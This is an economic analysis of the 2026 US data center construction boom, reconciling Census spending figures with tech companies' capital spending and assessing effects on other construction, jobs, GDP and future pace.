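AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion. That is 65%, although Fitzgerald gives 73%.

The Census Bureau's $85 billion figure is much smaller than the companies' $730 billion in capital spending mainly because it leaves out servers and other IT equipment, which account for more than half of that spending.

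In the low case, the four companies do $13 billion of the quarter's $22 billion of work, leaving $9 billion for everyone else. In the high case, they do almost twice the Census Bureau's total, which can't be right. The two measures can agree only if most of the uncertain steps are near the low case.

The other builders affect the comparison because much of what they build is for the same four companies. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas with an expected cost of $41 billion and will start paying to lease them in 2029 and 2028, respectively. The Census figure should include all of the construction work as crews do it. Meanwhile, Meta's capital spending would include at most its 20% share of the cost, and Fitzgerald isn't sure it includes even that. Alphabet had $152 billion of obligations at the end of September, including leases that hadn't begun. Some of that is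 presumably for buildings that landlords are putting up now, which won't appear in Alphabet's capital spending until later, if at all.

No published source gives the amount of US construction by landlords, developers and companies outside the four. It can only be calculated as the remainder after the other steps, so it includes any errors in them.

The mismatch may arise because the companies are paying well ahead for equipment and land, in which case the Census figure will keep rising as crews install what has already been bought. Or the Census figure may be too low, if imputation misses more of the work on fast-built data centers than the 25% undercoverage adjustment wrongly adds. The comparison is too rough to separate these effects, but it does not support the idea that the Census Bureau is overstating the boom.

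### What a gigawatt costs with the servers included

The full cost of a data center follows from its building cost and the building's share of the total:

full cost = building cost ÷ building share

The table uses the 20% share from Axios, Microsoft's 25% and Alphabet's 35%. It applies each to a building cost of $12 billion a gigawatt, the middle value used earlier. It then divides that cost using Turner & Townsend's breakdown for liquid-cooled data centers.

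| Cost per gigawatt | Building share 20% | Building share 25% | Building share 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | $48 billion | $36 billion | $22 billion |
| Power and cooling systems | $9.7 billion | $9.7 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Structure, site costs and fees | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Full cost | $60 billion | $48 billion | $34 billion |

Power and cooling make up 16% to 28% of the full cost, and the structure, site costs and fees make up 4% to 7%. At building costs of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, the full cost ranges from about $29 billion to $75 billion per gigawatt. Land and dedicated power plants would be extra.

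The company shares aren't ideal for this purpose because they reflect what a company bought in one quarter, not what a finished data center contains. A company expanding quickly pays for buildings before it buys the servers to fill them, which raises the building share. Replacing old servers in existing buildings lowers it.

Microsoft's results offer a loose check. Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity in the quarter to June, when its capital spending was $41 billion. That is within the range, but it isn't a cost per gigawatt, because some of the money was for capacity that will open later and Microsoft had paid for part of the new gigawatt in earlier quarters. The $41 billion also excludes operating leases.

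A gigawatt of data center capacity can also cost more without providing more computing power. When memory prices rise, the same servers cost more, so the same building makes up a smaller share of the total cost.

### The equipment that $85 billion of construction would house

The same shares give the value of the IT equipment that would go into a year of construction at August's pace:

IT equipment = construction × (1 − building share) ÷ building share

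| Building share | IT equipment per dollar of construction | IT equipment for $85 billion of construction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4.00 | $340 billion |
| 25% | $3.00 | $255 billion |
| 35% | $1.86 | $158 billion |

The range is therefore about $160 billion to $340 billion, based on prices at the time the equipment was bought. The upper half is more likely if Alphabet's 35% reflects buildings that don't have their servers yet. Using October's annual rate of $105.2 billion would raise the range to between $195 billion and $420 billion.

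This equipment arrives after construction, so these amounts are not estimates of what companies spent on servers in August. They also cover only the first set of servers. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years and parts of its data centers up to 40, so a building could house several sets of servers over its life.

### Checking against imports of large computers

The United States imports many of its servers, so trade data should provide an independent check. Traders Union's *U.S. data center construction soars to record $51 billion a year* reports that Politano, an analyst at Apricitas Economics, put imports of large computers at a record annual pace of $340 billion, up 130% over the year.

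That matches the top of the range above only by coincidence. The import figure dates from around the spring of 2026, when the Census Bureau estimated data center construction at an annual pace of nearly $51 billion. At that pace, the three building shares imply only $95 billion to $204 billion of IT equipment. Imports were almost seven times construction spending, whereas a building share of 20% implies IT equipment spending of four times construction.

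Timing further distorts the comparison, because servers that arrived in the spring went into buildings mostly built over the previous year or two, when construction spending was lower.

Several things could push imports above the amount needed for new data centers:

- Companies also replace servers in existing data centers and buy them for other buildings.
- Some imported computers leave the country again.
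- An annual pace based on one month can be far from a typical month's, because a few large shipments make a difference.

Import figures for finished computers exclude servers that American factories assemble from imported chips and parts, so the value of new equipment could be higher than those figures.

Imports fit the companies' capital spending much better. The four companies spent about $172 billion in the second quarter. After the same deductions as in the bridge, their purchases of IT equipment for the United States ran at an annual rate of roughly $225 billion to $315 billion. Imports of $340 billion would cover that and leave some for other buyers. So imports and capital spending are consistent on the amount of equipment, and the construction figure looks low.

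This is weaker evidence than it seems because the $340 billion figure is secondhand. Traders Union doesn't name the month or define "large computers." Before relying on the figure, a reader would need to find the month and product codes in the government's trade data and check whether other months give a similar rate.

### Adding the two figures, or dividing them

Adding August's $85 billion Census figure to the companies' $730 billion in capital spending, to get $815 billion of "AI investment," would count some spending twice. If Alphabet pays a contractor $100 million to install a cooling plant at a data center in Virginia, for example, that money counts toward both figures. The sum would also mix worldwide spending with spending in the United States.

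A better estimate of total US investment in data centers starts with the Census figure and adds an estimate of the IT equipment that companies installed in the country. Capital spending can help produce the equipment estimate, but only after subtracting spending on buildings, foreign sites and other assets.

August's $85 billion annual pace is 11.6% of the companies' $730 billion in capital spending, but this understates the share they spend on buildings. At Microsoft and Alphabet, the share spent on long-lived assets is two to three times as high. The $730 billion includes foreign data centers, warehouses and offices, which the $85 billion leaves out, so the other 88% is not all spending on chips.

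The ratio can change even if the building share doesn't. In both of these invented cases, technology companies have $100 billion of capital spending and put 30% of it into data center buildings:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| The companies' data center construction worldwide | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Part of it in the United States | $24 billion | $15 billion |
| US data center construction by landlords and others | $20 billion | $5 billion |
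| Census figure | $44 billion | $20 billion |
| Census figure ÷ capital spending | 44% | 20% |

The ratio is 44% in one case and 20% in the other, when the true figure is 30%. Changes in the ratio over time are no more informative, since it could rise if companies moved construction from Ireland to Ohio or rented buildings they would once have owned.

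## Judging the effect on other construction, jobs and economic growth

Data center construction ran at an annual pace of $85 billion in August, or 3.8% of the revised $2,227.4 billion pace for all US construction. Most other private building is shrinking, and some economists blame data centers for taking workers and credit. Data centers have probably displaced some projects, but weak demand for offices and factories looks like the bigger cause of the decline.

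### The share of total construction

Data centers make up a larger share of construction spending if the comparison leaves out roads, schools and housing. The table uses the U.S. Census Bureau's revised totals for August 2026 and shows both the first estimate for data centers and the revised annual rate of about $88 billion.

| Compared with | Annual rate | Share at $84.95 billion | Share at $88 billion |
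|---|---|---|---|
| All construction | $2,227.4 billion | 3.8% | 4.0% |
| Private construction | $1,680.3 billion | 5.1% | 5.2% |
| Private nonresidential construction | $782.3 billion | 10.9% | 11.2% |

Data center construction is too small to have much effect on total construction spending. Builders did $1,649.6 billion of work of all kinds in the first nine months of 2026, 2.9% less than in the same months of 2025. A change in housing alone can outweigh the data center boom. The annual rate of spending on housing fell by $49 billion between August and September, more than the data center rate had risen in the whole year to August.

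### Private building without data centers

Press reports and economists give very different figures for the decline in other construction:

| What remains without data centers | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All other private construction, including housing | Year to August 2026 | −5.3% |
| Other private nonresidential construction, first estimate | Year to June 2026 | −7.9% |
| Private nonresidential construction except offices of all kinds | Year to September 2026 | −3.5% |
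| Nonresidential construction except data centers and power, adjusted for costs | Year to autumn 2026 | −13% |

The 5.3% decline comes from EconoTimes, which subtracted data centers from the Census Bureau's private construction total for each August. That left $1,570 billion in 2026, about $88 billion less than a year earlier.

Anirban Basu of Associated Builders and Contractors calculated the 7.9% decline, according to Glass Magazine's *June Nonresidential Construction Spending Up on Strength of Data Centers* (2026). The bureau has since raised its estimate of June's growth, so the actual decline was probably smaller. In the November release, private nonresidential construction was 2.3% higher in September than a year earlier. Excluding offices and data centers, it fell 3.5%, from $668.7 billion to $645.0 billion.

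Harvard economist Jason Furman found in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that factory construction had fallen 22% after adjusting for costs, and that office and warehouse construction had each fallen 13%. Power construction rose 6%, probably in part to supply data centers.

Furman's 13% and the 3.5% are measures of the same slump. Private power construction ran at $153.1 billion in September 2025. If it grew 6% on top of a 5% rise in costs, it reached about $170 billion a year later. Without power, the 3.5% drop becomes a drop from $516 billion to about $475 billion, or 8%. Adjusted for costs, the drop is 12%, close to Furman's 13%.

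Data centers have also supplied most of the recent monthly growth. Total nonresidential construction, public and private, rose 0.7% in August to $1.309 trillion, according to Contractor's *Data Center Boom Drives Nonresidential Construction Growth in August* (2026). Data centers accounted for about $6 billion of that roughly $9 billion increase. Private nonresidential construction grew 1% in October, according to Obando's *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (2026). That is roughly $8 billion, about the same as the increase in data center spending.

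### How data centers could displace other building

Competition for **skilled labor** is the most direct way data centers affect other construction. Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle estimate that gross margins on data center projects are more than twice those on non-tech projects, so data center builders can afford to outbid others. They also found that data centers were pulling labor and equipment away from other projects, as reported in Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). Oxford Economics, a consultancy, cites reports that workers with specialized skills can double their wages by moving to data center projects.

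Electricians matter most here. Electrical systems make up about half the cost of a data center in Turner & Townsend's breakdown. If they make up 12% of the cost of an ordinary building, $1 billion of data center construction would need as much electrical work as about $4 billion of ordinary building. The true ratio for labor may be lower, since so much of a data center's electrical budget goes to equipment. If data centers hire so many electricians that other builders run short, the shortage could delay projects worth several times as much as the data centers.

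**Credit** affects projects everywhere. In *AI Versus Everything Else* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman argues that AI spending is the main reason long-term interest rates have soared. When the economy is near full employment, a surge in borrowing by one industry raises rates for everyone, so others invest less. Technology companies keep investing because interest rates matter less for chips that lose their value in a few years. An apartment building or a warehouse lasts for decades, so a small rise in rates can make it unprofitable.

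Rindels and Mericle found a much smaller effect. They estimated in August that AI-related debt had raised corporate borrowing costs by 0.05 percentage points and might have reduced other investment by $10 billion. Their estimate conflicts less sharply with Krugman's argument than it seems to, because he was writing two months later and about interest rates in general rather than companies' borrowing costs.

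Data centers also compete for **power connections and equipment**. The New York Fed (2026) says AI investment is straining resources including power grids and specialized labor. A factory that can't get a grid connection or switchgear may have to wait, even if its owner has the money and the workers.

### Other reasons for the decline

Office construction was already falling before data centers were large enough to explain it. Spending on offices other than data centers fell 18.5% in the year to May 2024, when data center spending was less than a third of its August 2026 level. Companies with half-empty buildings don't order new ones, regardless of how much electricians cost.

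Spending on factory construction is falling as crews finish the wave of chip factories that federal subsidies set off after 2022. According to EconoTimes, the economist Alex Tabarrok lists fading subsidies, tariffs and uncertainty among the possible reasons for weakness outside technology. Tariffs make steel and equipment more expensive, and a company unsure about next year's tariffs may put off building.

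Both sides of the debate over whether data centers displace other construction can cite interest rates. High rates would discourage ordinary construction even if AI had not raised them, and inflation above the Federal Reserve's target was another possible reason for them. Only the part of the increase in rates that AI borrowing caused counts as displacement.

Economists for the contractors' associations don't attribute all of the weakness to data centers. Ken Simonson of the Associated General Contractors of America said on December 1 that other projects were "being held back" despite demand for data centers and power. After the August data came out, Contractor reported that Associated Builders and Contractors had cited material costs, labor costs and higher Treasury yields, which the association expected to limit growth to a few segments. Data centers probably contribute to all three, but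 so do tariffs and inflation.

### Why falling totals cannot settle it

To measure displacement, one would need to know how much other construction there would have been without the data center boom. The Census Bureau's totals can't supply that. These three invented cases all produce the totals for August 2025 and August 2026:

| Other private construction | No displacement | One-for-one displacement | Data centers bring extra work |
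|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $1,658 billion | $1,658 billion | $1,658 billion |
| Change from other causes | −$88 billion | −$52 billion | −$98 billion |
| Change caused by data centers | none | −$36 billion | +$10 billion |
| August 2026 | $1,570 billion | $1,570 billion | $1,570 billion |

The last case could arise if utilities built enough power plants and lines for data centers to outweigh any projects lost.

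Data center construction rose by $36 billion, so even if every dollar had come out of other private construction, that would explain only 41% of the $88 billion decline. The actual share could be higher, because a shortage of electricians can hold up more building than the data centers replace, and the credit channel depends on all AI spending, not just spending on buildings.

Krugman also points to the technology boom of the 1990s, when other investment rose too because money from abroad financed much of the boom. This time, other investment has fallen as a share of the economy. But a falling share is weak evidence for the same reason as a falling total, since investment in offices and factories might have declined anyway. The share can also fall without any drop in the amount invested. Inflation-adjusted government figures cited by EconoTimes put private fixed investment at $4.14 trillion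 in the spring of 2023 and $4.65 trillion three years later. Investment in information-processing equipment and software rose from $1.21 trillion to $1.76 trillion. All other private fixed investment therefore fell by little more than 1%, though subtracting inflation-adjusted figures gives only an approximate result.

### Evidence from contractors and counties

Contractors' backlogs help to tell a shortage of workers from a shortage of customers. A backlog is the amount of work a contractor has under contract, measured in months. If ordinary projects were waiting for crews, backlogs should be long even at firms that don't build data centers. Basu's survey, as reported by Glass Magazine, found the opposite:

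| Members of Associated Builders and Contractors | Share of members | Backlog |
|---|---|---|
| With data center work under contract | 13% | 11.0 months |
| Without it | 87% | 8.5 months |

Contractors' profits also suggest that they have room for more work. In September, more than a quarter of contractors expected their margins to shrink over the next six months, according to *Construction's latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work* (Obando, 2026). Input prices had risen 11.2% in a year, and contractors had absorbed much of the increase. Firms with more work than they could handle would find it easier to pass on their costs. Construction job openings also fell in August, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *Data Center Boom Helps Offset Softer Construction Hiring* (2026).

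This is evidence against a general shortage of labor, but not against the credit channel, because a developer who cancels a warehouse over interest rates also leaves a contractor short of work. National averages can also hide local shortages. Oxford Economics thinks regional capacity, rather than a lack of projects, increasingly limits the industry.

Economists have compared places with and without data centers, which is a better way to find cause and effect. But developers may choose places that were going to grow anyway. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026), a study of US counties, therefore uses a "shift-share" method, which generally predicts local growth from broader trends and a place's earlier characteristics instead of relying on where companies chose to build.

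*Data centers and local economies in the age of AI* found lasting gains in employment, with the effects on construction strongest in the short run. If data centers only took workers from other sites in the same county, there should be no gain in construction. However, the construction result is fragile. According to a summary of the paper, published under the same title, it stopped being statistically significant after allowing for differences between states.

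Research published by Brookings, a think tank, also found that data centers create local jobs, though fewer than the industry claims. They had no effect on wages, but home prices rose 2% to 5%. If data centers were outbidding other employers for a large share of local workers, wages should have risen. But electricians could easily get a big raise without noticeably changing the average for all workers.

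Comparing counties can miss some of the construction that data centers displace. Crews travel, so a project in Texas may lose its electricians to a data center in Louisiana. And if borrowing for data centers raises national interest rates, it affects projects in every county, so a comparison between counties can't detect the effect. A more direct test would check whether school and warehouse projects near large data center sites get fewer bids, or higher electrical bids, than similar projects elsewhere.

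The evidence supports the claim that data centers displace some other construction. They are drawing skilled workers from other projects and raising borrowing costs somewhat, but short backlogs and the earlier slump in offices suggest that weak demand matters more. There is no good evidence that data centers caused the whole $88 billion decline.

### What the 319,000 jobs are

Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The bank's economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs looked at the kinds of construction work most exposed to data centers. They then estimated how far employment there had grown since 2022 beyond the broader trend in construction. In simplified form:

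jobs above trend = actual employment in exposed work − employment if it had followed the trend

The article's headline calls these "new construction jobs building data centers," but nobody counted workers at data center sites. An electrical contractor's employees might wire a data center one month and a hospital the next. If other work, such as power plants or chip factories, pushed employment in these trades above the trend, the estimate would presumably include those jobs too.

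A rough calculation suggests that it does. Data center spending has risen by about $90 billion at an annual rate since 2023. Suppose labor on site accounts for 30% of the cost, and a worker costs $120,000 a year including benefits:

$90 billion × 30% ÷ $120,000 = 225,000 jobs

To reach 319,000, labor would have to be about 43% of the cost. That seems high for buildings with so much expensive equipment. Both inputs are assumptions, but the result is close enough that Goldman's estimate is believable as a total for data centers and some related work.

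The estimate was 212,000 when Fortune reported it in June, so it grew by half in six months. Each job ends when its building is finished, so total employment stays high only while developers keep starting new projects.

Lichtenberg cites the 319,000 alongside 208,000 layoffs that companies have attributed to AI, but warns that the two figures aren't comparable. The layoff figure counts announced cuts but omits jobs that companies never filled, so the difference of 111,000 doesn't measure how many jobs AI has created.

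Other job figures also show large gains concentrated in a few industries. Sen (2026), in *The AI Buildout Is Now What's Powering the Job Market*, found that four industries tied to data centers, utilities and related infrastructure accounted for essentially all the net job growth in construction and manufacturing. In November, total US payrolls fell by 6,000, while nonresidential specialty contractors, which include electricians and plumbers, added 8,800 jobs.

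The gains are uneven across the country too. Only half of metro areas added construction jobs over the past year, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). Atlanta, one of the country's main data center markets, lost the most. Data center projects there evidently didn't offset weakness in the rest of its construction industry.

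### How the spending enters GDP

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

In GDP, data center construction counts as investment in structures, and servers count as investment in equipment. The GDP formula subtracts imports because its other items include goods made abroad, which aren't part of domestic production. An imported server therefore raises investment and imports by the same amount, and the two cancel out. Only the value that American firms add, such as transport, installation and the seller's margin, increases GDP.

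Furman assumes that imports make up about 10% of the cost of data center construction and close to 90% of the cost of computers. With those shares, $100 million of each has very different effects:

| | Construction | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | +$100 million | +$100 million |
| Imports | −$10 million | −$90 million |
| Direct effect on GDP | +$90 million | +$10 million |

In the $10 billion campus budget used earlier, data center construction cost $2.3 billion, servers and racks $6 billion, and network equipment $700 million. Furman assumes that 80% of communication equipment comes from abroad. The construction would then add about $2.1 billion to GDP over the life of the project, while all the equipment would add only about $0.7 billion. Construction therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of that spending and three quarters of its direct effect on GDP.

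### The contribution of a year's growth

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the annual rate of data center construction rose from $49.05 billion to $84.95 billion, or by $35.9 billion. Furman's figures imply that GDP is about $33.6 trillion a year. In current dollars:

direct contribution = $35.9 billion ÷ $33,600 billion = 0.11%

Subtracting 10% for imported materials and equipment leaves 0.10%. The boom in data center construction therefore added about a tenth of a percentage point to GDP growth over the year. (Official growth rates also remove inflation, which would lower this slightly.)

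Spending has grown faster lately, averaging about $66 billion in the second quarter and $89 billion in the third, both at annual rates. The increase equals 0.07% of GDP, or nearly 0.3 percentage points when annualized, as the government reports quarterly growth.

Other private construction fell by more, $88 billion, or 0.26% of GDP by the same calculation, so private construction as a whole subtracted from growth. Official GDP data for the first quarter of 2026 also show declines in investment in both housing and nonresidential structures, according to Fox Business' *US economic growth bounces back*. The blog MishTalk quotes the government's table of contributions to growth, in which structures subtracted 0.19 percentage points. The table has no separate line for data centers.

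### Comparison with estimates for all AI investment

Published estimates of AI's effect on the economy are much larger than 0.11%, partly because they include equipment and software. They also measure different things:

| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | AI investment in 2026 | about $600 billion, or 2% of GDP |
| Furman, November 2026 | Data centers and the computers and communication equipment in them | about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP |
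| Goldman Sachs, December 2026 | AI hardware investment above its 2022 level | $697 billion, or 2.1% of GDP |
| Federal Reserve economists, first quarter of 2026 | AI's contribution to growth, after imports | 0.73 points of 2.1% annualized growth |
| Furman, third quarter of 2026 | How much higher GDP is because of the buildout | about 0.3% |

August's $85 billion annual pace of construction spending is about a tenth of Furman's $840 billion and a seventh of Goldman's $600 billion. Those totals measure spending, and much of the money went to foreign manufacturers, so they don't show how much AI added to GDP.

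Federal Reserve economists Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen subtracted net imports of computers and parts from AI spending to estimate its contribution to growth. Without that subtraction, AI spending would have added about 1.2 percentage points to first-quarter growth, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, subtracting imports reduced the contribution of AI investment from 0.75 points to 0.14.

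Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* calls the Fed economists' method a "mechanical decomposition." The method divides growth among types of spending but doesn't estimate what growth would have been without AI. Without the boom, some of the same workers and money would have gone into other projects.

Furman tried to answer that harder question with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. Spending on data centers and their equipment had reached 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. About three quarters of it went on imports, leaving roughly 0.3% of GDP in extra domestic spending. The model also accounted for the Fed raising interest rates in response, which reduces investment in areas such as housing. Furman estimated that GDP was about 0.3% higher and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower as a result of the boom. The accompanying rise in stock prices roughly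 doubled the effect on GDP. These estimates come from a single model and leave out any productivity gains from using AI.

Furman had earlier calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software, which were only 4% of GDP, accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). People still repeat that number as the share of growth produced by AI investment, though it didn't include data center buildings. The share was so high partly because the rest of the economy was hardly growing. Furman said at the time that growth would probably not have been close to zero without the boom, since lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries.

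## Judging whether the pace will last

Spending on data center construction will probably stay near or above October's annual rate of $105.2 billion until at least the middle of 2027, because most of the work on projects that broke ground in 2026 is still to be done. Growth of 8% a month is much less likely to last, because by about February it would bring spending up to the level that this year's new projects can support.

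### From groundbreaking to spending

Construction starts count a project's whole value at groundbreaking, so a surge or slump in starts takes many months to show up in the Census Bureau's spending figure.

A data center that takes 24 months and $12 billion to construct costs relatively little early on, when crews grade the land and pour foundations. Spending peaks when they install the electrical and cooling systems, then drops as the work shifts to testing.

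| Months since the start | Share of the work | Work done | Work per month | Added to the annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 15% | $1.8 billion | $300 million | $3.6 billion |
| 7–12 | 30% | $3.6 billion | $600 million | $7.2 billion |
| 13–18 | 35% | $4.2 billion | $700 million | $8.4 billion |
| 19–24 | 20% | $2.4 billion | $400 million | $4.8 billion |

The project adds most to the Census figure more than a year after groundbreaking. If it broke ground in January 2026, crews would do $5.4 billion of the work in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2027. If it broke ground in July, they would do $1.8 billion in 2026, $7.8 billion in 2027 and $2.4 billion in 2028.

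This profile is invented. It peaks at 5.8% of the work a month, which is somewhat faster than the Census Bureau's average for large projects, which peaks at 4.6%. The $12 billion excludes servers, as the Census figure does.

### What broke ground in 2026

ConstructConnect publishes monthly figures on data center starts. The table combines Guckes and Bell's *Data Center Report* for March, April, July and August 2026 with their September report.

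| Month of 2026 | Starts | Year to date |
|---|---|---|
| January | $25.2 billion | $25.2 billion |
| February | $11.5 billion | $36.9 billion |
| March and April together | about $13.3 billion | about $50.2 billion |
| May | $7.9 billion | $58.1 billion |
| June | $22.3 billion | $81.5 billion |
| July | $2.7 billion | $84.1 billion |

(The months don't add up exactly because ConstructConnect revises earlier ones. It later raised January to $25.5 billion, for example.)

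The value of data center projects breaking ground fell from $22.3 billion in June to $2.7 billion in July because the projects were smaller. Twenty-three broke ground in each month, averaging $970 million in June and $117 million in July. More than half of July's total came from one $1.5 billion campus in Texas.

January's starts were just as concentrated, with two $10 billion projects making up almost 80% of the total. If both had started a few weeks later, January would have come to $5.2 billion and February to $31.5 billion, with little change in the amount of building. A single month's starts are therefore almost useless for judging whether the pace will last. The January to July average of $12 billion a month is more informative.

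Lists of planned projects give some evidence about the following months. In September, Guckes and Bell counted 85 projects worth $78.7 billion that were due to start by the end of the year, and warned that none was certain to break ground. Their March report listed $92.1 billion of projects that might start between February and July. Starts in those months came to about $59 billion, or 64% of that amount, though some may not have been on the list. If the same proportion held for the September list, starts would total $50 billion, or $10 billion a month from August to December.

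ConstructConnect's *Autumn 2026 Construction Starts Forecast* (2026) is more optimistic, projecting that data center starts will rise by $77.4 billion in 2026. Added to ConstructConnect's current figure of $72.5 billion for 2025, that would bring the 2026 total to about $150 billion, which would require $13 billion in starts a month from August on. The forecast projects slower growth from 2027 through the end of the decade.

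Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Drive Billions in U.S. Q4 Kickoffs* reports $160 billion of starts planned for the fourth quarter alone, twice what ConstructConnect listed for five months. The total most likely includes servers, or projects at an earlier stage, so it shouldn't be compared with ConstructConnect's starts or the Census figure.

### What the starts imply for 2027

Applying the 24-month profile to all of ConstructConnect's starts gives a rough forecast of spending, which can be checked against past months. For August 2026 it gives an annual rate of about $90 billion, compared with the Census Bureau's revised figures of $88 billion to $90 billion. For October it gives $98 billion, 7% below the bureau's first estimate. Some of this agreement is luck, because the profile is invented and the calculation uses approximate monthly starts for 2025.

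The next table extends the calculation under three assumptions about starts from August 2026 on:

| Annual rate of spending | No more starts | $6 billion a month | $12 billion a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | $94 billion | $103 billion | $112 billion |
| June 2027 | $79 billion | $108 billion | $137 billion |
| December 2027 | $34 billion | $88 billion | $141 billion |
| Total for 2027 | $72 billion | $104 billion | $135 billion |

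The first column is unrealistic, but it shows that projects started by July would supply $72 billion of work in 2027. The rates published so far suggest that spending for all of 2026 will be around $80 billion, so 2027 could nearly match it without any new projects.

The middle column shows how late a slowdown would appear in the Census figure. If starts had fallen by half in August 2026, spending would still be around October's level in June 2027. It would decline in the second half of 2027, about a year after the drop in starts.

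Growth slows sharply even in the last column. Starts of $12 billion a month can support at most $144 billion of spending a year. Spending was at an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, and at 8% growth a month it would reach that limit in four months. A full year of that growth would bring the annual rate to $265 billion, which would take starts of about $22 billion a month. ConstructConnect has recorded starts that large in only two months, January and June, and all its averages are far below that.

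### Why starts and spending don't match one for one

Ken Simonson of the Associated General Contractors of America wrote in his NAIOP column that "there is no simple formula" for turning construction starts into spending. Construction times vary widely, and a project's final cost can be far from the first estimate. The firms that track starts also classify buildings differently from the Census Bureau.

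Dodge's and ConstructConnect's figures for construction starts don't always agree with each other either. Simonson gives the example of apartment buildings, where Dodge reported a 13% rise in starts in the first nine months of 2025 and ConstructConnect reported a 6% fall. The two firms may track different projects, or differ on when a project began and which costs count as construction.

Figures for construction starts also change after publication. The *February 2026 Data Center Report* (Guckes and Bell, 2026) put 2025 starts at $77.7 billion, including $44.4 billion in the fourth quarter. By August, the 2025 total was $5.2 billion lower.

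The Census Bureau adds 25% for missing projects, so $10 billion of starts could end up as $12.5 billion of measured spending. But starts can also overstate near-term spending, because a tracker may record a whole campus when crews break ground on its first building, even if the last one is five years away. To avoid this problem, ConstructConnect tracks Project Kestrel, a $100 billion development, separately from its lists of planned projects. Counted at full value, the project would add more to one month than all the starts from January to July.

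Starts are thus better evidence about the direction of spending over the next year than about the exact amount.

### Contractors' backlogs

Associated Builders and Contractors asks its members about their backlogs each month, and firms with data center work consistently have longer ones:

| Survey month | With data center work | Without it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 10.9 months | 8.0 months | Associated Builders and Contractors' *ABC Contractor Backlog and Confidence Slip in October* (2025) |
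| May 2026 | 11.6 months | 8.6 months | FloorDaily's *Construction Backlog Indicator Rose to 9.1 Months in May* |
| September 2026 | 11.3 months | 8.3 months | Contractor's *ABC Construction Backlog Falls to 8.1 Months in October* (2026) |
| October 2026 | 11.5 months | 7.6 months | Contractor |

The overall backlog fell by 0.6 months in October 2026. Anirban Basu, the association's chief economist, attributed the drop largely to the 88% of contractors with no data center work (Obando, 2026, *Construction backlog growth streak snapped in October*).

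Backlogs at data center builders have barely lengthened in a year when spending almost doubled, probably because backlog is measured in months of work at a firm's own pace. A contractor that does $100 million of work a month and has a backlog of 10.9 months holds $1.09 billion in contracts. If its pace rises to $190 million a month, a backlog of 11.5 months amounts to almost $2.2 billion. A steady number of months is therefore consistent with contracts growing as fast as spending.

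On December 1, Basu said that approved projects would sustain the boom for "the next few quarters," as Peck reported. That fits both the calculation from starts and the backlog, which stood at 11.5 months of work at the end of October, enough to last until the autumn of 2027. But the backlog only shows that these firms can stay busy at their present pace, and is weak evidence that they will keep speeding up. The backlog also includes any hospitals and factories they are building.

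There is no sign yet that demand for the buildings is too low. The real estate firm CBRE found that only 1.4% of capacity in the leasing market was vacant in the first half of 2026, while the amount under construction was up 25% (Sharma, 2026, *Data center market faces all-time low vacancies despite record-breaking construction*). If the boom slows in 2027, the cause is more likely to be a lack of power, permission or money than a lack of tenants.

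### Power and electrical equipment

In some metropolitan areas, a new data center now has to wait seven to ten years for a grid connection, according to an estimate in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for SemiAnalysis by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026). Most critical electrical equipment takes more than a year to arrive, and manufacturers quote three to five years for one component of large transformers.

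In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the 140 data centers due to open that year would be late, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). News outlets later turned a similar estimate into the claim that "half of data centers are canceled," which spread that spring. Sightline's database contained only nine canceled projects in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), though more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had been delayed.

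Knuhtsen and colleagues object that these counts take developers' announcements at face value. In the six months to June, their forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that large technology companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those built to rent out. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast, so outsiders can't easily check it. But the Census data give it some support, because construction kept accelerating through October, which would be strange if half of the year's projects had been canceled.

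The delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues do accept show how differently a shortage can affect spending:

- Oracle's planned campus in New Mexico was to make its own electricity from gas. The developers first ran into air pollution limits, then failed to get permission for the pipeline to cross state land. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. In June, Oracle was still telling investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027.
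- At a New Jersey data center for the cloud company Nebius, the developer promised the first 50 megawatts in four months. It took ten or eleven. The shell went up very quickly, but suppliers delivered late and the cooling and electrical work took much longer.

A project that can't get power may never break ground, which lowers the Census figure a year or more after construction should have started. Late equipment at a site under construction affects spending in the same month, usually by spreading the cost over a longer period. If the $12 billion project took 36 months instead of 24, its average contribution to the annual rate would fall from $6 billion to $4 billion. A finished building that sits idle for lack of electricity doesn't reduce the figure, because the bureau has already counted the work.

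The first kind of shortage may already be coming. Developers added 25 gigawatts of new projects to their plans in the fourth quarter of 2025, half as much as in the third, because utilities had long queues of customers waiting for power, according to an analysis by the research firm Wood Mackenzie reported in CIO Dive. Starts still set records in 2026, so developers evidently had plenty of older projects to build. The drop in new plans would affect starts only when those older projects run low.

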